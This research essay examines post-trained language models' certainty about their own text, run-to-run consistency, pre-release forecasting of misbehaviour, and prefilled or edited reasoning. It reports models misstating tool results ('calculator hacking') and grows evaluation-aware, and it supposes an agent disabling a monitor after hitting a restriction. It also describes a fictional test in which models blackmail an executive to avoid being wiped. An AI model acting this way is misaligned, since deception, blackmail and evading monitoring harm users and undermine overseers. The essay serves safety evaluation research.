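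The branching factor, like the effect of a model's own text in Olmo 3, changes early in post-training. In one series of models that wrote stories, Yang and colleagues found that supervised training lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training then lowered it to 2.17, whether by DPO or by PPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model trains on answers it has just written. (In the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an earlier model, DPO lowered the branching factor by more than supervised training did.)

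The base model already seems capable of the low-entropy way of writing. Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3 70B answer questions, and whenever it was unsure of the next word, a small post-trained model supplied one. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. A few typical assistant opening words were enough to lead the base model into text it could predict well.

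### Settled topics and fixed outlines

Some of the certainty is about which topic to choose. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, along with seven similar requests on subjects such as sports and inventions, and collected 50 answers to each. In all eight cases, the post-trained model repeated the same topic across its answers far more often than the base model did.

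They then started the answer for the model with a few words on a particular topic, such as "Haggis is". The post-trained model's entropy over the next 300 or so tokens was higher when the prompt had left the choice of food open than when it had asked about haggis. In the base model it was lower, presumably because the words settled a question that had been open. This suggests that the post-trained model had already settled on a topic before its first word, and that a different topic disturbed it. (The model could also report, when asked, that somebody had started its answer.)

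Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that a model trained with human feedback follows a common outline across its answers to the same prompt. They collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and adjusted the sampling so that this model and a base model used about equally varied wording. In the feedback-trained model's answers, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the answers on average. When asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, it wrote many of the same passages in the same order, with varied text in between. The base model's answers had no such common outline.

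On its own text, the trained model gave the most likely next token an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base model. It predicted text from other sources less well than the base model did, including web pages, news, scientific papers and even collections of assistant conversations. Extra training on each kind of text did not close the gap. The higher log loss that Cao and colleagues found after instruction tuning is the same effect.

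Li and colleagues think the trade-off may be fundamental. They argue that a model has to predict roughly what it will write later in order to write a long, coherent answer, so it has to keep its own future text predictable. But to predict what other people write, it has to allow for everything they might write. The argument is reasonable, but a model could in principle do both by distinguishing the two situations. Post-trained models already do this to some extent, since their entropy is much higher on human text than on their own. Li and colleagues show that the training methods of the time damaged prediction, but not that every method must.

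### Certain words, uncertain answers

A narrow distribution makes a model more robust to unlucky draws. Yang and colleagues had models reason through science questions, first with a temperature of 0.6 and truncation, then with plain random sampling. The base version of Llama 3 70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5% accuracy, while the post-trained version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. But a post-trained model with 8 billion parameters fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, so the protection is incomplete.

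They also asked how much accuracy varied when models answered the same questions repeatedly. The last column gives the variation when the model answers each question 16 times and the most common answer counts:

| Model | Branching factor | Standard deviation, one answer | Standard deviation, 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, reasoning | 1.23 | 14.3 | 3.2 |
| 70B, post-trained | 1.28 | 16.4 | 5.1 |
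| 70B, base | 1.31 | 27.8 | 9.2 |
| 8B, reasoning | 1.23 | 27.1 | 9.1 |
| 8B, post-trained | 1.31 | 31.5 | 12.9 |
| 8B, base | 1.35 | 36.4 | 14.1 |

Yang and colleagues call the branching factor a strong predictor of consistency. Among models of the same size, it ranks them correctly by consistency. But the two reasoning models have the same branching factor, and the smaller one varied almost twice as much as the larger one. The smaller one was about as inconsistent as the large base model.

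A reasoning model's output can be much harder to predict as a whole than a short answer, even when each token is easier to predict. By the chain rule, the entropy of a whole text is the sum of the entropies at each step. At a branching factor of 1.23, each token adds only 0.21 nats, but 5,000 tokens of reasoning add up to about 1,000 nats. A 200-token answer with a branching factor of 1.31 totals only 54 nats. Most of the uncertainty in the reasoning may concern the wording and leave the answer unchanged.

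The outcome of a run can also be hard to predict when the average entropy per token is low. Suppose a model is completely certain of 9,999 tokens out of 10,000, and the remaining one is an even choice between two ways to solve a problem, only one of which works. The average entropy is about 0.00007 nats per token, but half of the runs fail.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, whether a model behaves the same when it gets the same prompt again, from perturbation stability, whether it behaves the same when irrelevant details of the prompt change. Entropy directly reflects only sampling stability. A model can give one answer to a question with near certainty and a different answer to a rewording of it with the same certainty, and entropy will be low for both prompts.

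Narrow distributions sometimes go with stable answers. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models with survey respondents, reports that people gave matching answers to reworded questions about 85% of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90% of the time, and eight others always did. But Scout also agreed with opposing statements about personality more often than people did, so its answers could be stable under rewording and still contradict one another. On another question, reversing the order of the options changed the share choosing the first category by 4.4 percentage points among people and 10.6 points for a Mistral model. For three other models, the change was close to zero.

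### Which errors vary from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail the same way each time. They had Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models attempt the same tasks at least 30 times each, and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much single answers differ from that average. The researchers' main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance. Here is how it works for a question with four options, with squared distance as the error, so that a wrong answer counts as 2 and a right one as 0:

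| What the model does over many runs | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2.0 | 0% |
| Is right 40% of the time and picks each wrong option 20% of the time | 1.2 | 60% |
| Is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks the same wrong option | 0.2 | 90% |

The last model is by far the most reliable, although it has the highest share. A rising share means that more of the remaining errors would disappear on another try, not that the model is getting less reliable.

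On science questions, software tasks and questions about risky behaviour, the share of variance rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This is partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. To allow for this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each task at the median length. The longer attempts still had a clearly higher share of variance, although their accuracy was about the same.

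Even so, this doesn't show that length causes inconsistency. A run may be long because the model took an unusual approach or got into trouble early. Allowing more reasoning improved accuracy and slightly reduced the share of variance for every model except Sonnet 4. If writing more made models inconsistent, that share should have risen. More likely, unusual runs tend to be long, and extra room to reason gives a model more chance to find its mistakes.

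A small experiment by Hägele and colleagues tests the mismatch between training and use more directly. They trained transformers, with teacher forcing, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a curved surface in small steps. When a model then followed its own predictions, the share of error from variance grew with each step. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently. The variation in this experiment does seem to come from the model's own output, though the task is far simpler than writing and the models had no post-training.

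Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Averaging o4-mini's answers over $E$ attempts made variance proportional to $1/E$ and left bias unchanged. But an agent can't average over several attempts once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

These findings are consistent with the low entropy of post-trained models. Entropy is an average over all tokens, while the variance in these experiments is in results, such as the option a model picks or the tests its program passes. A long run has more points where a single word can change the result, even if nearly all the words between them are predictable. Low entropy can also make an error more persistent, because a model that assigns high probability to one continuation of its own text seldom samples a word that would lead away from the error.

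### Right once and right every time

The newest models are also less consistent than their scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

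A little instability is enough to produce a drop of that size. Four independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, all succeed 88.5% of the time. But the failures must be scattered, because a model that always failed the same 3% of families and never any others would score the same when required to be consistent. The best five models also succeeded at least once in every family, so they were able to answer every type of question. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

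We can learn little about long outputs from these results, because the answers are short and 73% of the errors were in visual perception, where a model may misread a picture and then describe its mistake with complete confidence. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models had improved significantly on the test over the previous six months.

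Users need to know how often a model will fail at the work they intend to give it. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a benchmark score indicates this only if the test resembles the intended use or someone can justify generalizing from one to the other. Average entropy is an even less direct measure, because it doesn't reflect whether the model's output is correct.

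### Measuring certainty and results together

No study here measured both entropy and results in the same long runs while controlling length. A researcher could build tasks from 10, 100 or 1,000 similar steps, so that length wouldn't depend on how well a run was going. A program would check the final result. The same model would attempt each task 100 times with one prompt and 100 times with reworded prompts, first with plain random sampling and then with users' default settings. If results varied more on the long tasks while entropy per token stayed low, longer outputs would be harder to predict in the sense that matters to most users.

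To find where the variation arises, the researcher could stop each run at several points and sample 50 continuations from each. Suppose that half of all runs succeed, so the variance of the result is 0.25. Suppose also that after the first tenth of the text, half of the beginnings lead to success 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Differences between beginnings then account for 0.16 of the variance, or 64%, and the rest of the text accounts for the remaining 0.09. Someone who has read the first tenth could predict the result correctly up to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who has only the prompt.

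Yang and colleagues tried something similar when they had a small reasoning model regenerate its answers from the 25th or 200th token. Accuracy dropped, more sharply from the 200th token, which they take as a sign that the model had committed itself. But if a model continues its own beginnings with the same settings, the new texts have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, and so the same average accuracy. The drop must come from some other difference, such as the sampling settings or the choice of beginnings. A more useful measure of commitment is how much the success rate varies from one beginning to another.

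Another comparison would show whether it matters that the model wrote the beginning itself. The researcher would replace some of the beginnings with another model's, matched for length, progress and correctness. Post-trained models should have higher entropy after these. If they still succeed as often and their results vary no more than before, their certainty about their own text reflects only its style. If their results become less consistent, that certainty helps make the results of long tasks consistent.

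## Can developers forecast how a model will behave once released?

Before releasing a model, developers want to know how often it will mislead users, such as how many replies in 100,000 will claim work that the model hasn't done. The model's certainty about its next word doesn't tell them this. They need rates for millions of future conversations, but they can test the model only on existing text, either prompts their staff wrote or conversations users had with an older model. After release, conversations will contain the new model's own answers and users' responses to them. Forecasting therefore has the same gap as training, between existing text and text that the model helps generate.

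### Replaying old conversations

Many safety tests use prompts chosen because they were likely to cause trouble, so the tests show how a model can fail but not how often it will. Models can also recognise these tests. When OpenAI researchers showed records of standard tests to GPT-5.2, it labelled 99–100% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reused real conversations instead. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

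1. The developer picks random points in recent conversations with the older model where a user has just sent a message, and deletes everything after that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each known kind, a grading model counts the replies that show it. Their share of all replies is the forecast.
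5. After release, the same grading model scores real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with personal details removed, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They forecast three releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model came out. The other two forecasts were retrospective. Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

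| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but the behavior became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

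### Direction and size

Over the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts for 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where they predicted no change because no model ever failed them. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts on 7 of 10, a much smaller difference.

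According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. A fairer test is to compare the forecasts with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model.

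The researchers made this comparison with log loss, applied to replies instead of tokens. If the forecast rate is $p$ and the actual rate is $\theta$, the loss is

$$-\big[\theta\ln p+(1-\theta)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a lower loss on 11 of the 20 behaviours than assuming that nothing would change, but its average loss was slightly higher. Common behaviours dominate this average. The simulation did much better on tool results and much worse on untrue facts, and these differences almost exactly cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

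Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. This split favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. Developers do care most about large changes, but before release nobody knows which behaviours will change that much.

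The method may be more useful for discovering problems than for measuring them. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that release. But calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in these releases, so the evidence is a single success with a fairly common behaviour.

### Does it matter who wrote the opening?

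When GPT-5.4 replies in an old conversation, it continues answers that GPT-5.2 wrote. To find out how much this distorts the forecasts, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations after release. Let $r(5.4\to5.2)$ be the rate of some behaviour when GPT-5.4 continues openings from GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ the rate when it continues openings from its own, and $r(5.4)$ the actual rate in use. The total error then splits into two factors:

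$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor is the effect of the openings, and the second is the effect of every other difference between the simulation and ChatGPT, such as the software that generates the replies and the results that tools return. If the openings double a rate and the software halves it, for example, the two effects cancel and the forecast is exactly right by luck.

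The openings never changed a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors came from the simulated environment. For calculator hacking, the total error was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 (21 / 2.5 = 8.4). The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected.

This is some of the best evidence on how much off-policy prefixes matter in ordinary use, because it comes from real conversations and a recent post-trained model. It suggests they matter moderately. The measurement also includes any change in what users asked between the two periods, so the effect of authorship alone may be smaller, or larger if the two effects partly cancelled. On the other hand, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and earlier turns written by another developer's model might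 have differed more from what the tested model would write. Some openings also contain little or no earlier text by a model.

A test with much older conversations gave a similar result. The researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, and regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of them. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They were only somewhat worse even though both the users' requests and the model that wrote the earlier answers had changed.

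GPT-5.2 also didn't seem to classify replayed conversations as tests more often than real ones. It labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real ones. However, these were GPT-5.2's own conversations, so the result doesn't show whether a model can detect that another model wrote the history.

### From one reply to a long run

The simulation regenerates only a single reply. Even forty messages into a conversation, all the earlier answers come from the older model, so the simulation misses any persona drift that the new model's own answers would have caused. The researchers say that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

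The simple model of self-conditioning shows how a simulation that uses an older model's histories could give a wrong forecast. Suppose a model's error rate is a basic rate plus half the share of bad answers in its history. An older model with a basic rate of 3% then settles at 6%, and a better new model with a basic rate of 1% settles at 2%. But in the simulation the new model reads the older model's histories, in which 6% of the answers are bad, so its measured rate is 1% + 3% = 4%. If the basic rates are swapped, so that the new model is the worse one, 2% of the answers in the older model's histories are bad, and the simulation gives 3% + 1% = 4% instead of the true 6%. In both cases the forecast is too close to the older model's rate.

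The results fit this pattern. Of the 12 large changes whose direction the simulation got right, 10 were larger in reality than in the simulation. This is weak evidence for self-conditioning, because choosing the largest real changes tends to produce the same pattern by chance, and errors in the environment could produce it too.

An agent's reply can be very long, because the simulation regenerates everything the agent does after the user's last message, including its tool calls. The new model then continues a good deal of its own output. But the tools become a bigger problem, because an unreleased model that can act on live systems might do the damage the test is supposed to forecast, and nobody can fully reconstruct the earlier state of those systems.

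Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with a coding agent, and gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical command could return the same result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could execute commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and responses
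- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, a judge model was shown one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all of them, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 regenerated its own runs, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in the real runs.

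The results are promising, but a better judge might have done better. The original run also helps less when the new model takes a different path. The simulation is therefore probably least realistic when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, which is also when developers most need a forecast.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulation predicted GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 when working as a coding agent inside the company. Monitoring of actual use found increases of similar size. Some of the openings came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast relied only partly on an older model's text. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much in the meantime.

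Two months later, a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks produced 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The difference is too large to be chance but hard to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Leaving out every task where either model showed such awareness did not shrink the gap. However, the graders relied on the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour, so part of the gap could be misbehaviour that the graders missed. Interpreting such results may be getting harder, since GPT-6.2 Astra shows still more signs of evaluation awareness, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

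### Behaviour too rare to observe

In these experiments, deployment simulation could not measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has a 90% chance of containing no case.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by using its elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly drawn answer shows the behaviour being tested for. A query that produces a safe answer once may still produce a harmful one on the thousandth try. Small probabilities add up over a large deployment, but much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

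These highest values grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. For large $n$, the researchers assume that

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-s}$$

which is a straight line when both sides are on logarithmic scales. They estimate $c$ and $s$ from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the line.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least an $e^{-20}$ probability (about 2 in a billion) of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least an $e^{-10}$ probability (about 5 in 100,000). The exponent halves when the queries are ten times rarer. If it keeps halving, one query in 10,000 reaches $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, and one in 100,000 reaches $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%. Developers could then anticipate these riskier queries even if the test never produced a harmful answer.

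The team tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from as few as 100 of them, and compared the forecasts with results from the rest. In 72% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of 10 of the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. These errors are less serious than they sound because most of the probabilities were tiny.

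In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one harmful sentence. This takes only a single pass through the model, but it misses every other wording. In a smaller experiment, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku write 100 or more complete answers to each query. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

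The experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked. They also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to a model's answers break this assumption, and so do ordinary long conversations, because a new model's answers become part of its later inputs even if its users behave as before.

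### Testing the forecasts on long outputs

For chats, a developer could first group the forecasts by the number of earlier replies. After release, the new model would regenerate the fortieth reply in its own conversations and in the older model's. If the rates in the two sets still differed by no more than a factor of 2.5, the older model's conversations would be an adequate substitute even that late in a chat. If the factor grew with each turn, the new model's own earlier replies would be a likely reason, and a forecast would have to include them.

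Forecasting how a model will behave late in a conversation requires simulated users. OpenAI already tests its models in long conversations with simulated users on subjects such as mental health, but it makes these users deliberately difficult, so the results don't estimate how often a behavior occurs in real use. A simulation of ordinary users could first be tried on a model already in use. If a behavior were as common in simulated conversations with GPT-5.4 as in real ones at the first, tenth and fortieth replies, there would be good reason to trust the same simulation for its successor.

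Rare behaviour in long runs is harder to forecast. Jones's method could use whole tasks instead of single queries, but seeing at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 behaviour with 95% probability takes about 3,000 runs of a task. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to use fewer samples for single queries. It alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to write it:

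$$\text{weight}(y)=\frac{p_{\text{original}}(y)}{p_{\text{altered}}(y)}$$

Weighting answers this way is likely to become unreliable for long texts, because each answer's weight is a product of ratios, one for each token. If the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.05, a set of 100-token answers is about as informative as a set 78% as large drawn from the original model. That figure falls to 8% at 1,000 tokens and almost zero at 10,000, because a handful of answers carry nearly all the weight.

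Researchers could also estimate the risk in stages. Suppose an agent disables a monitoring system only after meeting a restriction and looking for a way around it. It meets a restriction in 10% of runs, looks for a way around it in 10% of those, and disables the system in 10% of those. Researchers would run the agent 100 times, save the ten or so runs that meet a restriction, restart the agent 100 times from those points, and do the same with the runs that look for a way around it. About 300 partial runs would then give a rough estimate of the 1-in-1,000 risk, and the agent would always be continuing its own text. This works only if researchers know which warning signs to look for, and the forecasts would still need checking against real runs after release.

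## Control through text: prompts, prefilled answers and edited reasoning

The easiest way to influence what a language model writes is to write part of its prefix. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text by anybody, so it will continue text that a developer, a user or an attacker supplies. Prompting depends on this, and so does prefilling, in which someone else writes the first words of the model's answer. For example, a programmer who wants a table can start the answer with the column headings, and the model will usually add the rows.

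Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the opening of the answer and $y$ the rest. By the chain rule,

$$p(z,y\mid x)=p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

A prefill skips the first factor, which makes it useful for studying rare behaviour. If a model would write a certain opening once in a million answers, a tester who supplies that opening needs one run instead of about a million. The second factor is the same whoever wrote $z$, because the network computes its probabilities from the tokens alone. Inserted text can therefore affect a model differently from text the model wrote itself only if the inserted text is unlike what the model tends to write.

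Safety training that is concentrated on the opening of an answer is weaker when someone else supplies that opening.

### Handwritten and resampled thoughts

Developers can also intervene in a reasoning model's written thinking. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing so. One inserts a sentence from elsewhere into the reasoning. The other has the model write many possible next sentences and keeps one with the desired meaning.

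The researchers used a fictional scenario in which the model handles a company's email and reads that the new technology chief will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail, then generated 100 continuations from every sentence to find which sentences mattered. At the five most influential points in each chain, they inserted a sentence that might deter blackmail, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern. They did the same with a whistleblowing scenario.

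The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from other models or from the same model's reasoning in another run. To produce the on-policy sentences, the model continued its reasoning several times from the exact point of the edit, and software kept the sentences closest to the intended meaning. Off-policy sentences changed the final rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, while on-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects and in the best cases eliminated the behaviour.

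The difference was much smaller in the text right after the insertion:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

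So the models usually reacted to handwritten sentences, but the reaction seldom changed the outcome, perhaps because a vague doubt can change a plan without improving it. In one example, a model was considering the passcode needed for the wipe when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then turned to exploiting the affair.

Resampled sentences also tend to fit their context, and some of their advantage may come from this rather than from the model having written them. For example, "However, that's speculative" responds to a particular idea in the sentence before it. In another test, an agent could see the model's token probabilities while composing sentences. Its sentences still worked less well than resampled ones, so making a sentence likely is not enough to match resampling.

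Resampled sentences don't have this advantage on every task. On mathematics problems, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than resampled ones and had no immediate effect in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3%. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Editing also worked in *InT* (2026), where a model compared its failed solution with a reference solution, located the first error and wrote a single step to correct it. The model solved more hard problems by continuing from that step than by starting again or receiving a hint.

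Edits can also change the reasoning without changing the answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models often recovered from inserted random text but needed more reasoning to do so, often over 50% more. Paraphrasing the existing reasoning made models less robust. It also shortened the reasoning that followed by about 60% for most models, apparently because it removed expressions of doubt.

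Resampling can also take many attempts. If a model's next sentence would express doubt 5% of the time, finding one that does takes 20 samples on average, and 59 samples give a 95% chance of at least one. If the model would never express doubt at that point, resampling can't produce such a sentence.

### Why deleted steps come back

Deleting a step from the model's reasoning often fails. The emails, the deadline and the earlier reasoning that led to the step are still in the prefix, so the model writes it again.

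When a model regenerates a deleted reasoning step, the step looks less important than it is. Suppose a model commits blackmail in 90% of runs that contain a plan to do so and 10% of runs that don't. If the plan returns in 80% of continuations after someone deletes it, the blackmail rate is $0.8\times90\%+0.2\times10\%=74\%$. Deleting the plan lowers the rate by only 16 percentage points, although runs with and without the plan differ by 80.

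Macar and colleagues therefore measured what they call resilience. The software resamples from the point where a sentence was deleted and searches the new text for the closest match to that sentence. If the match is similar enough, the software resamples again from the match, repeating the process until the idea no longer returns. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. The researchers then compared outcomes with the idea present and with it completely absent.

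Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their absence made almost no difference to the outcome. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more, but this is partly a result of the method. A run that doesn't end in blackmail has little reason to contain a blackmail plan, so choosing runs without the plan also chooses runs with a different ending. The same bias would exaggerate the importance of self-preservation statements, so the finding that they had almost no effect is more convincing. That finding still concerns only what the models wrote, and the researchers don't claim that it settles what happens inside them.

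### Can a model tell that someone else wrote part of its answer?

Some models can detect prefilled text, at least when asked. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* with harmless either-or questions, such as whether indie games or blockbuster games are better. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for the option the model had not chosen, either as reasoning, as roughly the first 25 words of the answer, or as a complete earlier reply.

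They measured whether the model says, when asked afterwards, that some of the text was not its own (detection), and whether it returns to its usual preference (resistance). For example, after an inserted opening in favour of colour-coded folders, Opus 4.5 finished the sentence and then wrote that it would actually lean toward text labels.

Opus 4.5 detected 9% of the opposing texts when they were earlier replies and 35% when they were reasoning, and it never disowned text it had written itself. Four of the eight models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) detected almost nothing. The table shows what changed the odds in the other four:

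| Model | Detection, if another model rephrased the text | Detection, if the text opposed the model's preference | Resistance, if the text opposed the model's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | × 4.7 | × 1.7 | × 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | × 5.7 | × 1.8 | × 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | × 22.7 | × 1.7 (could be chance) | × 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | no change | × 3.7 | × 13.5 |

The Claude models relied mainly on style to detect inserted text, and Gemini on content. In all eight models, resistance depended on content, and rephrasing had little consistent effect on it. Resistance is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected the inserted text. A model with a stable preference may return to it whoever wrote the opening, and it won't show resistance if the text already matches that preference. Detection didn't guarantee resistance. When the researchers supplied the first words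 of the answer, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but went along with it in 28% of cases.

### The question changes the answer

In the standard question, the researchers told the model that someone might have inserted text and asked for an immediate verdict. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted texts a model detects and the share of its own texts it correctly claims, so guessing gives 50%. In a comparison of wordings, Opus 4.5 scored 72% on opposing reasoning with the standard question. A list of signs to look for raised this to 86%, and letting the model reason first raised it to 96%. The model did worse than with the standard question in every setting when asked only whether it had written every word, with no mention of tampering.

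Warning Opus 4.5 before it answered increased detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45 points. The warning also caused some overcorrection, as the share of answers that departed from an untouched earlier reply rose from 1% to 12%. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) similarly tells models that somebody may be editing their reasoning. Tests with such a warning measure what a model can detect once alerted.

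Without an alert, models rarely mention it. Wang and colleagues replaced single replies in existing conversations and gave the results to 14 models. When asked for the probability of tampering, the best, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked a replaced reply above an original one about 80% of the time. When simply asked to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on a replaced reply, and they seldom did. (The original replies came from public collections, so this tests whether a reply looks out of place, not whether a model knows its own writing.)

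The reasons models give for a verdict may not be the real ones. G. and Lindsey repeated their test with openings such as "Haggis is" for an open question about food. This time, they told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer, and had it give a verdict after finishing. In the five subject areas where short openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

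As a model reads, it stores internal numbers for each token to use later. After the model had finished its answer, the researchers replaced the numbers stored for the open question with those for a request to describe haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In the opposite test, the model had chosen its own topic, and a swap made it wrongly report a prefill in all eight areas, but only when the swap came at the right time.

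The verdict therefore seems to depend on comparing the answer with a topic set while the model processed the question. In one transcript, however, the model's stated reason was that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. The comparison is also separate from the surprise signal that helps lower a model's entropy on its own text, so a model could react to foreign text without being able to report it.

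### Tests built on prepared transcripts

Some safety tests give a model a transcript in which it has already begun to misbehave and check whether it continues. If the model treats the transcript as someone else's work, a refusal to continue is weaker evidence of what it would do after misbehaving on its own.

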